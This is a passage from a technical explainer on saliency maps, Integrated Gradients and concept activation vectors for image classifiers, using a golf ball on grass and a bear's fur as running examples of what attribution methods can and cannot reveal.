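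The more informative result comes from crowd workers, who compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had produced each one. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, rounder and more focused on the labelled object. For "dog", 71% of the answers called the Grad-CAM map larger and 14% the HiResCAM map. The potted plant was an exception, as only 22% called the Grad-CAM map larger and 68% the HiResCAM map. In one photograph of a potted plant, Grad-CAM highlighted little besides the plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the picture. This is the closest example to the golf ball, because Grad-CAM left out surroundings that the network had used. The network was a modified ResNet, though, so the example shows only that such a fault can occur.

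Although Grad-CAM was less faithful, it overlapped slightly better with the true outlines of the objects, scoring 31.8% on the ResNet variant against 29.1% for the more faithful map. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with the object should never be used to test an explanation.

A test closer to the network's behaviour covers part of the picture with a patch and compares the change in the network's score with the map's values there. Selvaraju and colleagues did this on 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Three older methods, including CAM, had correlations between 0.168 and 0.220. Grad-CAM was therefore the best of the four but still a poor guide to the effect of covering a region. The patches may cause part of the disagreement, because they can disturb a network in ways other than hiding part of the picture.

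### When surroundings do light up

Class-activation maps do sometimes highlight an object's surroundings. This is a common problem in weakly supervised localisation, where researchers try to find objects using only class labels. A map for "train" can cover the rails, because rails appear in so many photographs of trains. *Background-aware Classification Activation Map for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) cites a paper from the same year on the related task of segmentation, titled *Railroad is not a train*. The rails are an error for someone who wants to outline the train, but Draelos and Carin use the same example to argue that a correct explanation should highlight the rails if the network used them.

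*Combinational Class Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2019) reports that the map for the highest-scoring class can wrongly highlight background or suppress parts of the object, and that maps for lower-scoring classes tend to bring out the background. For the golf ball photograph, one of those lower-scoring maps might well show the grass, but only as support for its own class. We could learn little from it about whether the grass also supported "golf ball".

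Zhou and colleagues applied CAM to photographs of human actions and found that the maps often highlighted the objects people were using rather than the people. The map for "cleaning the floor" highlighted the mop, and the map for "cooking" highlighted the pan and bowl. Yu and colleagues report a similar case from their reconstructions of VGG-16, where the part of the picture that remained at the end for the class "mousetrap" was the head of a mouse.

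Grad-CAM has also helped expose a biased classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but was only 82% accurate in a later test. The Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers then added more female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same. Accuracy on a more balanced test set was then 90%.

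The map directed attention to the face, but it could not have shown that gender was the problem, because a face also has an age, an expression and a skin colour. That part of the explanation came from the pattern of mistakes and the make-up of the training pictures.

De Santis and colleagues deliberately created an even clearer case by training small networks on photographs of taxis, cucumbers and zebras stamped with a letter for their class. When every training photograph had its letter, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients both highlighted the "T" for taxis and the "C" for cucumbers. These networks use global average pooling, which avoids the problem of uneven gradients, and the letter is small, so its contribution is concentrated in a few cells.

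A lawn is spread out and presumably isn't the strongest cue for a golf ball, whereas the face and the letter were both compact and were the strongest cues their networks had. Researchers working on localisation have long complained that class-activation maps cover only the most distinctive parts of an object. Belharbi, Pedersoli and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Evidence Matters in Interpretable Histology Image Classification*, describe most later work on CAM as an attempt to fix this, and *Region-CAM* (2025) still gives it as a reason for proposing a new method. If the maps tend to miss the less distinctive parts of the object itself, they probably also miss weak evidence in the background.

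Grass should therefore appear in a map for "golf ball" if its heat per cell is close to the peak. This is most likely when the ball is tiny, blurred or partly hidden, so that the network gets little evidence from it. Next to a sharp, well-lit ball, the same grass can contribute just as much to the logit but be almost invisible in the map. Grass will also be missing from the map if other evidence in the same cells cancels it, if the average gradient of its feature maps is near zero, or if the network has recorded it in the cells on the ball.

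Fur may well be bright enough to see on a class-activation map, especially in a close-up where the coat fills the picture and no head or paw dominates. But the map still wouldn't separate the fur from the bear's colour and shape.

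## What gradient-based maps leave out

Grad-CAM gets its weights from gradients, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, so both depend on what a gradient measures. A gradient measures how a slight change to a pixel would affect the logit, but it doesn't measure how much the pixel, at its current brightness, has added to the logit.

### Small changes and large contributions

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients and illustrated the problem with a score that depends on a single number:

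$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$$

The score rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. This flattening is called saturation. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the score would fall to 0 if $x$ did.

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) faded a photograph in from black and recorded the output for the correct class from Inception V4, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The output rose while the picture was still dim and soon levelled off. By full brightness it hardly changed, so the gradients there gave little information about what had produced the output.

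A probability has to level off because it can't exceed 1, but a logit can level off too, even though it has no upper limit. The example above needs only weights and the step that replaces negative values with zero, and VGG-16's fully connected layers have both. In the networks that CAM requires, the logit is a weighted sum of the last feature maps, so saturation can't occur between those maps and the logit.

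A gradient can also be large for something that contributes nothing to the class. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) computed gradients for "cat" in a photograph of a cat and a dog. The gradient map marked both animals, much as an edge detector would. One reason is that the probability of "cat" also depends on the score for "dog".

### Two cues when one is enough

Suppose a bear score depends on fur and head shape, and either is enough for the full score:

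$$f = \min(1,\ \text{fur} + \text{head})$$

In the photograph both cues have the value 1, so they add up to 2 and the score is 1. A slight change to either cue leaves the sum above 1, so both gradients are zero. Completely removing just the fur or just the head also leaves the score at 1, because the other cue is enough to produce it, but removing both lowers the score.

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, a reference input meant to represent the absence of any cue, and moves to the real input in a straight line. The credit for input $i$ is

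$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the score, $x$ is the real input, $x'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the distance input $i$ moves.

If the baseline for the bear sets both cues, fur and head, to zero, each cue equals $\alpha$ along the path. Both gradients are 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$, while the cues sum to less than 1, and zero after that. Each gradient averages 0.5 and each cue moves by 1, so each gets a credit of 0.5.

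This improves on the gradient, which gives fur nothing. But how much credit fur gets depends on the other cue. If the head has the value 3, the sum reaches 1 at $\alpha = 0.25$, so the head gets 0.75 and fur gets only 0.25, even though fur alone would still be enough for the full score.

The opposite case is a score that needs both cues, such as the smaller of two values. The table compares three ways to measure one cue, using made-up scores of both kinds.

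| Score | Values | Cue measured | Gradient | Drop in score after removing the cue | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, fur + head) | fur 1, head 1 | fur | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| min(1, fur + head) | fur 1, head 3 | fur | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| min(ball, grass) | ball 3, grass 1 | grass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(ball, grass) | ball 1, grass 3 | grass | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, removing the grass would reduce the score to zero, yet Integrated Gradients gives the grass no credit. The ball has the smaller value at every point on the path, so it gets all the credit.

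Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a score of this second kind, with values of 1 and 3. A rival method averages over the possible orders of adding the cues and gives each cue half the credit. They write that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

Saturation might partly explain why the published saliency maps missed the bear's fur. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the photograph itself, so it would give little weight to a fur detector whose effect had levelled off. Saturation can't explain why Integrated Gradients also missed the fur, although a strong head cue could have reduced the fur's share of that attribution.

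### Credit that adds up to the score

For any baseline, the credits from Integrated Gradients add up to the difference between the score of the real input and the score of the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is called completeness. It holds because each small step along the path changes the score by the sum of every pixel's gradient times its change in value. The method adds up these contributions separately for each pixel, so together the pixels' attributions equal the total change in the score.

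In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points on the path:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With $m = 1$, the approximation uses only the gradient at the photograph, so the saturation problem returns. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral. They recommend checking that the credits add up to the difference in scores and using more points if they don't. De Santis and colleagues used 300 points for their concept scores.

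Completeness fixes the total credit, but a region with a large share of it can still be hard to see on the map. Suppose the golf ball logit is 2 for a black image and 14 for the photograph, so the credits add up to 12. The lawn gets 4, spread over 30,000 of the picture's 50,176 pixels, and the ball gets 8, spread over 2,800. The average lawn pixel then has less than 5% of the credit of the average ball pixel. The grass would look blank on most colour scales, as it does in a class-activation map, even though it accounts for a third of the rise in the logit.

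Computing the map at the last convolutional layer doesn't change this ratio much, because the number of cells covering the lawn and the ball shrinks by about the same factor. So the same dilution could have hidden the grass in the published golf ball picture.

Positive and negative credits can also cancel. The lawn's credits would still total 4 if some pixels added up to 104 and the rest to −100. Sturmfels and colleagues plot absolute values, as is common, which would make this lawn brighter than the ball. A region's brightness is therefore not a reliable guide to its net contribution.

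Pixel-level maps do show surroundings in some pictures. Sundararajan and colleagues' map for a cabbage butterfly also highlights the leaf under the insect, and they suggest that this context may contribute to the prediction. Sturmfels and colleagues' map for a goldfinch highlights the green background, and they list this among the results a viewer might find unintuitive. Neither map comes with a test of whether the network needed the leaf or the greenery.

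### Dark fur and a black baseline

The usual baseline for photographs is a black image. Its pixels have the value 0, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is the pixel's brightness in the photograph. A perfectly black pixel therefore gets an attribution of 0, however much the network depends on it.

Kapishnikov and colleagues show a map for a photograph of a black beetle. The map leaves out the middle of the insect and marks bright background pixels instead. Sturmfels and colleagues found the same with the black parts of a killer whale. A baseline of any other single colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour.

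Suppose a pixel of a dark bear's fur has a brightness of 0.05 and a pixel of the surrounding snow has a brightness of 0.9. If the average gradient along the path from a black baseline is the same for both, the snow pixel gets 18 times as much credit. With equal average gradients, a pixel of a white golf ball would also get more credit than a pixel of darker grass.

Giving no credit to an input equal to the baseline is reasonable when the baseline represents a missing feature. But black can represent either a missing feature or actual black fur, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. In a medical analogy from Sturmfels and colleagues, a model might rightly predict great danger for a patient whose blood sugar is zero, but a baseline of zero would give blood sugar no credit for the prediction.

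This problem can't explain the published bear figure, whose maps start from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer rather than from pixels. A zero in a feature map means the detector did not respond at that position. Dark fur can still produce a strong response in a fur detector, and an all-zero baseline would not erase that response.

### Changing the baseline or the path

Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives to a black baseline. One sets each pixel to the value furthest from its value in the photograph, so black fur gets a white baseline and a large factor. But this baseline contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it is hard to describe as an absence of the bear.

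A blurred copy of the photograph is closer to what people usually mean by missing information. With the blurred copy, the map gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours and more to fine detail. On the bear, it would probably highlight the strands of the coat but not its brown colour, which the blurred copy still has, so the map would only partly show whether fur mattered.

A baseline of random noise avoids favouring one colour, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance, and the map will miss what is there. Averaging over many noise images reduces this problem. Expected Gradients instead averages over baselines drawn from a chosen distribution, such as the training photographs. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that using training photographs often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. Grass might therefore appear on such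 a map even if the network had ignored it.

Kapishnikov and colleagues combine a black and a white baseline. A pixel with brightness $v$ is $v$ away from black and $1 - v$ away from white, so the two distances add up to 1 for every pixel, and the black beetle gets credit. That credit may still be wrong, because the gradients come from images along two artificial paths.

The path from the baseline to the image is also a choice. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) replaced the straight line with a path that brings in the least important pixels first. For a photograph of a flower pot, the new map had less noise outside the pot. Removing marks outside the object helps if they are noise, but around a golf ball some of them might be evidence from the grass. A pixel that already equals its baseline still gets no credit, since it doesn't change along the path.

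Several proofs show that the straight line is the only path with certain desirable properties. One such property is that two inputs with the same role in the network and the same value must get the same credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews these proofs and points out that each fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance. The proofs give good reasons to prefer Integrated Gradients over other methods in its family, but they don't establish that it gives fur the right credit.

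*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) still uses a black baseline, with 50 to 300 steps, but it applies Integrated Gradients only to selected units in the layer before the logits. Together, the values of these units guarantee the predicted class whatever values the other units take, and removing any one unit from the set would break the guarantee. If fur and head shape each guaranteed "bear", the set would contain only one of them, depending on the order in which the algorithm examined them. The resulting map can correctly show what is sufficient for "bear" and still leave out the fur.

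### Adding up the credit in a region

Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that the credit given to a single pixel is unreliable and that the sum over a larger region is better. They tested this with an artificial score for pictures of two pixels. The score was 1 when both pixels had the value 127 and dropped sharply if either changed. Elsewhere, they set the score to random values of at most 0.5 on a grid and smoothed between them. Both pixels are equally important near 127, but in some of these functions Integrated Gradients gave one of them no credit. Random values along the path from the baseline, far from the picture being explained, had shifted all the credit to the other pixel.

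In the photograph of the cat and the dog, each animal had some pixels with positive credit for "cat" and some with negative credit. The total credit was positive over the cat's box and negative over the dog's. Although this is only one picture, it shows that summing credit over a region can distinguish the two animals when individual pixels do not.

Their method, XRAI, first cuts the photograph into overlapping segments, using six settings so that the result doesn't depend too much on one segmentation. It computes Integrated Gradients with the black and white baselines. It then builds up a mask $M$, starting from nothing and repeatedly adding the segment $s$ with the largest gain:

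$$g_s = \frac{1}{\mathrm{area}(s \setminus M)} \sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

$A_i$ is the credit of pixel $i$, and $s \setminus M$ is the part of segment $s$ that the mask $M$ doesn't yet cover. The segments are ranked by the order in which they enter the mask.

The gain is the credit per unit of area, so a large lawn can still rank low. In the golf ball example, the ball has more than 20 times the lawn's credit per pixel and enters the mask first. A picture that shows only the top 5% of the area would contain no grass. To see the lawn's contribution, you need to add up the credit over the whole lawn, which gives 4 out of 12. The segments make that sum easy to compute, but XRAI's usual heatmap doesn't display it.

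Region sums help less with the bear. The sum over the whole animal combines the credit for its fur, shape and colour. Smaller segments can separate the head from the back, or the outline from the middle of the body, and a large sum for the middle would make it less likely that the model relied only on the outline. But that sum could still come from the brown colour or the texture of the fur, because both are in the same pixels.

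### What a small attribution does not rule out

Even an exact sum of the attributions over the lawn doesn't show how the score would change if the lawn changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a whole group of methods, the attribution alone can't determine this.

Their result covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, the method treats each input as if it were on its own. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, another widely used method. The proof rests on two assumptions:

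- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. A black image normally meets this condition.
- The possible networks include ones that behave in any chosen way near the photograph and follow simple piecewise-linear functions further away. Reasonably large networks that replace negative values with zero, as VGG-16 does, can usually do this.

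In images close to the photograph, a network's score might not respond to the grass at all, or it might rise with more grass. For these or any other two behaviors, and for every possible attribution value, there is a network of each kind in which the grass gets exactly that value. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which kind of network they have.

In the simplest case, grass is the only input, with a value of 0 in the baseline and 1 in the photograph. In one network, the score is always 0. In another, it falls linearly from 0 to −3 as the grass goes from 0 to 0.5, then rises linearly back to 0 at 1. By completeness, the grass has an attribution of zero in both networks. But in the second, reducing the grass from 1 to 0.9 lowers the score by 0.6.

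Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem in terms of a test that uses the attribution to decide whether the network has a given behaviour. Sensitivity is the test's worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. For any such test,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip does equally well. They extend the proof to groups of inputs, so summing over a lawn is no way around it.

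A zero or small attribution for grass therefore doesn't show that the network ignores grass, and a positive one doesn't show that more grass would raise the score. A plain gradient is more reliable than Integrated Gradients for determining whether a sufficiently small change to an input would alter the score, but it fails for larger changes, such as removing the lawn.

The theorem covers the worst case among all the networks that could have produced an attribution. It doesn't show that a particular trained network's attributions are misleading, and training might favour networks for which attributions work well. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility by training ten small convolutional networks on each of three image collections: handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday classes. For 20 test images, they varied sampled pixels by up to 10% of their range and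 checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing, but so did plain gradients and two other local methods.

That experiment is stronger evidence against interpreting the attributions of individual pixels than against summing them over a region, such as the grass around a golf ball, where only the theorem applies. A single pixel rarely matters much to a classifier, and the total attribution for a whole lawn could be more informative than the attribution for one blade of grass.

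As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the network many times on changed inputs. For ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a specified dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method can't cover every possible change to a lawn. Replacing the lawn with a few other backgrounds, as suggested earlier, is a narrower test that needs only a few runs per photograph. The concept scores for grass and fur need this kind of check too, because they start from Integrated Gradients applied to feature maps.

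## How grass or fur becomes a direction inside the network

To give grass a score, researchers must first find which of the network's internal numbers correspond to grass. VGG-16 has no output for grass, and the 512 feature maps in its last convolutional layer have no labels. Researchers usually run photographs of grass through the network and compare the resulting activations (the numbers in the feature maps) with those for other photographs. This gives a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in a layer's activations that points from random images towards images showing the concept.

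### From photographs to a vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) as part of TCAV, a method that tests how sensitive a network's prediction of a class is to a concept. The analyst collects photographs of the concept and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at a chosen layer. In some experiments, Kim and colleagues used 30 concept photographs from a search engine. The network needs no retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its classes.

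At VGG-16's last convolutional layer, each photograph becomes a list of 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 numbers. This list is a point in a space with 100,352 dimensions. Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the grass points from the random ones. For activations $z$ it computes

$$v \cdot z + b$$

and answers "grass" if the result is positive. The points where the result is zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The vector $v$ is at right angles to this boundary and points to the grass side, and it is the CAV.

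De Santis and colleagues use a simpler construction for Visual-TCAV, the method that scored the grass and the fur. They average the activations of the concept photographs, average those of the random photographs, and subtract:

$$v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

They chose this difference of means because a 2019 dissertation by Martin and Weller found that it gives more consistent vectors than linear classifiers do.

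The two constructions can produce different vectors even with perfect data. Suppose feature map A responds to grass and to bright light, feature map B responds only to bright light, and bright light is equally common in both sets of photographs. A classifier can separate the sets best by subtracting B from A, which cancels out the light, so its vector has a negative weight for B. But grass has no effect on B, so the difference of means gives B a weight of zero. The classifier's vector is better for detecting grass, while the difference of means better describes what changes in the network when grass is present.

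### One weight for each feature map

De Santis and colleagues then average the CAV over the layer's 196 positions to get a pooled-CAV, which has one weight for each of the 512 feature maps. According to *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025), averaging each photograph's activations over positions before subtracting gives the same vector. The weight of a feature map is therefore its average response in the grass photographs minus its average response in the random ones. The table illustrates this with invented values for four feature maps.

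| What the feature map responds to | Average in grass photographs | Average in random photographs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass blades | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Green surfaces | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sky | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Dog faces | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Pooling suits a texture because grass looks much the same wherever it appears. Without pooling, the vector has 196 separate weights for each feature map. If most of the example photographs show a lawn at the bottom, the vector has large weights for grass there and small ones for grass at the top. It would then only partly match a photograph of a golf ball taken from above, with grass on every side. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier method for treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as two concepts.

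Pooling also leaves the classifier with fewer weights that can fit chance patterns. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained classifiers to detect buildings without pooling, the vectors often responded to the upper corners of the picture. They suspect that the corners showed whether there was sky, and so whether the photograph was taken outdoors. Pooled vectors were much less likely to respond to the corners.

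A pooled-CAV contains no information about how features are arranged in the image. Curved edges could give the same averages whether they form a circle or are scattered across the image. This hardly matters for grass or fur, but it might matter for the golf ball's spherical shape, unless a feature map already responds to whole circles.

### How many photographs are enough

For some concepts, De Santis and colleagues collected 30 example images each with a search engine. For concepts from the Describable Textures Dataset, a collection of texture photographs, they used all 120 available images. For others, they generated images with Stable Diffusion, using only the concept's name as the prompt. These generated sets had 200 images each, and someone had to remove errors and artefacts by hand. For networks trained on ImageNet, the comparison set was always 500 random images.

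The generated concepts were pews, fresco, arches, sky, pipes and brass. Grass and fur are not among them, and the texture dataset is organised by adjectives such as "striped", so the examples of grass and fur probably came from a search engine, which would mean 30 photographs of each.

To test whether 30 images are enough, De Santis and colleagues started with 120 images of "striped" and 75 of "steeple". They drew 50 random subsets at each of four smaller sizes, recomputed the pooled-CAV from each subset, and scored the concept on the same 50 photographs of zebras or churches. With 30 images, the score differed from the full-set score by less than 0.01 on average for both concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even five images gave a rough estimate. An error of 0.01 is negligible for a concept that scores 0.5, but less so for one that scores 0.05. A concept rated "somewhat relevant", such as the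 grass, may have a fairly low score.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on ImageNet with *ConEx*, a method discussed below. They measured how closely their vectors matched new examples of the same concepts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was 0.55 with ten examples, 0.68 with 50 and 0.71 with 200.

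De Santis and colleagues also added random images to the concept sets, as if the analyst had collected carelessly. Adding 30 random images to 30 real examples raised the score only slightly. The reason is mostly arithmetic. If half of the "grass" set is random, its average is halfway between the two original averages, and subtracting the random average gives

$$\frac{\mu^{+} + \mu^{-}}{2} - \mu^{-} = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{2}$$

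The vector is half as long but points the same way. Visual-TCAV divides the weights by the largest one before using them, so the length makes no difference there.

The same arithmetic limits the error when some of the random images contain the concept. ImageNet has 117 classes of dog breeds, so about 59 of 500 random images would show dogs if the images were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes. Their fur shortens the vector for fur without changing its direction much. The dog images may even help, because they also show dog faces and so reduce the weight of the feature maps that respond to dog faces.

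These tests used only "striped" and "steeple", in the final layer of a variant of ResNet-50, so they don't directly cover grass or fur in VGG-16. The subsets of 30 also came from the same 120 images. If nearly all of those images share an unwanted feature, nearly all the subsets will too, and the result will be stable but wrong.

### When the vector contains more than grass

Any two sets of photographs give a CAV, even if both are random, because with so many dimensions a linear classifier can nearly always find a boundary. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried 148 concepts on a ResNet-50, and the classifier separated its training images perfectly for every one. To rule out accidental vectors, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV with different random images, typically 500 times. They keep a concept only if its TCAV score differs consistently from the neutral value.

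That test removes vectors that depend on the choice of random images. It doesn't remove sky from a grass vector, because the grass photographs contain sky in every run. They also contain a lot of green and outdoor light, and some probably contain trees, fences or cows. In the table above, the feature map for sky has a weight of 0.4 because photographs of grass show more sky than random photographs do. Photographs of fur also tend to show animals' eyes and ears, and often a brown coat.

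Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much a vector can depend on what usually appears alongside an object. For each of several objects, such as horses, dogs and cars, they trained a first classifier on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. They then ran it on more photographs without the object and collected those it wrongly accepted. For "horse", these might be pictures of empty pasture. They trained a second classifier with the wrongly accepted photographs in place of the real examples, so none of its training photographs had been labelled as containing a horse.

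On new photographs, half of which contained the object, the first classifiers were right 81% of the time on average, and the second classifiers 74%. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

This doesn't mean that 74 of the 81 points come from surroundings, because the first classifier chose the training pictures for the second, and some of its mistakes may have been reasonable. A cow's legs and coat are much like a horse's, so a classifier trained on cows would find many horses. Still, high accuracy doesn't show that a vector represents the object itself.

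A more direct test kept the object in each test photograph and replaced the background with a random image. The table gives the results for pooled vectors as percentages. The last column is the share of the vector's positive evidence inside the object's outline.

| How the vector is made | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Evidence inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 84.8 | 57.1 | 18.6 |
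| Difference of means | 82.3 | 53.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained with object outlines | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 |

With new backgrounds, the difference of means, which Visual-TCAV uses, was barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the drop may come from the editing, since pasted backgrounds create artificial edges and a new background can shift all the results past a threshold set on ordinary photographs. The low shares in the last column are also less bad than they look, because some objects are small and a cell just outside an outline can still respond to the object. But the difference of means did worst on both measures that concern the background.

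The vectors do carry meaning, though. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tested moving a photograph's activations slightly in the direction of their "dog" vector. This raised the probability of the dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes. A vector for grass would probably also capture much of the concept of grass, mixed with some sky and the color green.

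### Making the vector more specific

The simplest remedy is to change the comparison photographs. Kim and colleagues suggest "relative" CAVs, which compare a concept with related concepts instead of random images, such as stripes with dots and meshes. For grass, the comparison set could contain green outdoor scenes without grass, such as hedges and algae-covered ponds. If the average responses in these pictures are 0.3 for grass blades, 1.4 for green surfaces and 0.8 for sky, the weights in the earlier table become 1.7, 0.1 and 0. For fur, the comparison set could include brown objects and animals without fur.

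Adding a few unusual examples of the concept does much less. If 99 of 100 grass photographs contain sky, adding one without it hardly changes the average. Averaging limits the effect of a few good counterexamples just as it limits the effect of a few random images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues give this as the likely reason the difference of means didn't improve with more training photographs, while classifiers did.

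Another remedy is to use outlines of the concept within each photograph. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained these vectors to predict, at every position in the layer, whether the concept is there. In a photograph of a lawn under a blue sky, the positions in the sky then count as counterexamples, so a weight for sky makes the predictions worse. They also generated images that strongly activate each vector. The images for vectors trained with outlines had less water around the boats, less road around the cars and "less grass or hay" around the horses.

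These vectors need outlines for every training photograph, and they did worse on ordinary photographs. They also tended to favour textures over other parts of an object. The vector for "car" responded to shiny metal, while the one from an ordinary classifier responded more to wheels and road. This may be harmless or even helpful for grass and fur, but it would be a problem for the golf ball's roundness. The method also can't completely separate neighbouring things, because a position on the lawn draws on pixels outside it.

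Elisha and colleagues cut the concept out of the image before computing the difference of means. They keep only activations from inside the segment and use segments of other concepts for comparison. On three networks, the average similarity between these vectors and new examples was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for vectors made from whole images. The new examples were also cut-out segments, which gave the vectors made from segments an advantage. When the researchers used Visual-TCAV's way of building vectors in their own system, the heatmaps became somewhat worse at identifying the pixels the classifier depended on.

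An analyst can also subtract an unwanted direction afterwards. If $v$ is the vector for a concept and $u$ the vector for what should not be in it, both of length 1, the corrected vector is

$$v' = v - (u \cdot v)\,u$$

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this for "car", using the vector trained on wrongly accepted photographs as $u$. Road and vegetation became much less prominent in the images generated from the corrected vector. However, $u$ may also contain some of the concept, so subtracting a vector for "green" from one for grass might remove part of what the network uses to recognise grass.

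Sorting photographs by their similarity to a vector also helps show what the vector responds to. Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits in the example pictures. For grass, an analyst could sort photographs of lawns, dry yellow grass, snooker tables and green carpets. If the snooker tables ranked above the yellow grass, the vector would mostly represent colour. However, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that sorting missed many unwanted features, and that the response to the corners of the picture was hard to see without a map of where the vector responds.

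Ramaswamy and colleagues showed in 2023 that concept-based explanations can also change with the dataset that supplies the examples. Analysts can guard against this by building the vector several times from separate collections, such as searched photographs, generated images and crops from ImageNet, and distrusting a score that varies a lot between them. Brown and Kvinge showed in the same year that someone can manipulate such explanations deliberately. Publishing the example images makes manipulation harder, and an independent analyst can collect new ones to check the result.

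Finally, the chosen layer may not represent the concept well. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers where the "dog" vector no longer had a noticeably greater effect on dog breeds than on other classes, even though later layers usually make concepts easier to separate. This could affect fur in VGG-16, where evidence from grouped image patches suggested that some fur information becomes part of dog-face detectors by the last convolutional layer. The difference of means gives a fur vector even if the layer represents fur poorly, so the analyst should compare several layers.

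### When nobody thinks to ask about grass

All of this requires someone to suspect that grass matters and collect photographs of it. An analyst who tests only dimples and roundness won't find out whether the network uses grass. Several methods therefore look for concepts in the network's activations without anyone having to name them first.

CRAFT starts from photographs that the network has assigned to a class, including wrong assignments, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. It cuts them into random crops, passes the crops through the network and averages each feature map over positions. The result is a table of numbers $A$ with one row for each crop and one column for each feature map. CRAFT then approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

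$$A \approx U W^{T}, \qquad U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a direction in the activations, and so a candidate concept. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop. No number in either matrix can be negative, so concepts add together and can't cancel. For golf balls, one direction might combine feature maps that respond to grass, and another might combine those that respond to the ball. A crop showing some of each would have a positive amount of both concepts. A person interprets and names a direction by looking at the crops with the largest amounts of it.

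Fel and colleagues found six concepts for the class "chain saw" in a variant of ResNet-50. Two seem to be the saw's engine and blade, and the others a human head, jeans, a tree trunk and vegetation. In another example, the network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel", and the two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow. The researchers didn't have to guess any of these concepts beforehand.

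Random cropping should also work well for the grass around a golf ball. When a lawn covers most of the picture, most of the crops will show grass, so the large area that makes grass faint in a heatmap would make it easier to find by cropping.

Some concepts are hard to name because they combine several things. In these cases, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer. If a concept for "bear" combined furry heads with furry backs, this step might separate fur from the shape of the head.

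Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, argue that random crops can split up things the network recognises as a whole or land on irrelevant areas. Their method, Activation-Based Concepts, uses the feature maps to decide where to crop:

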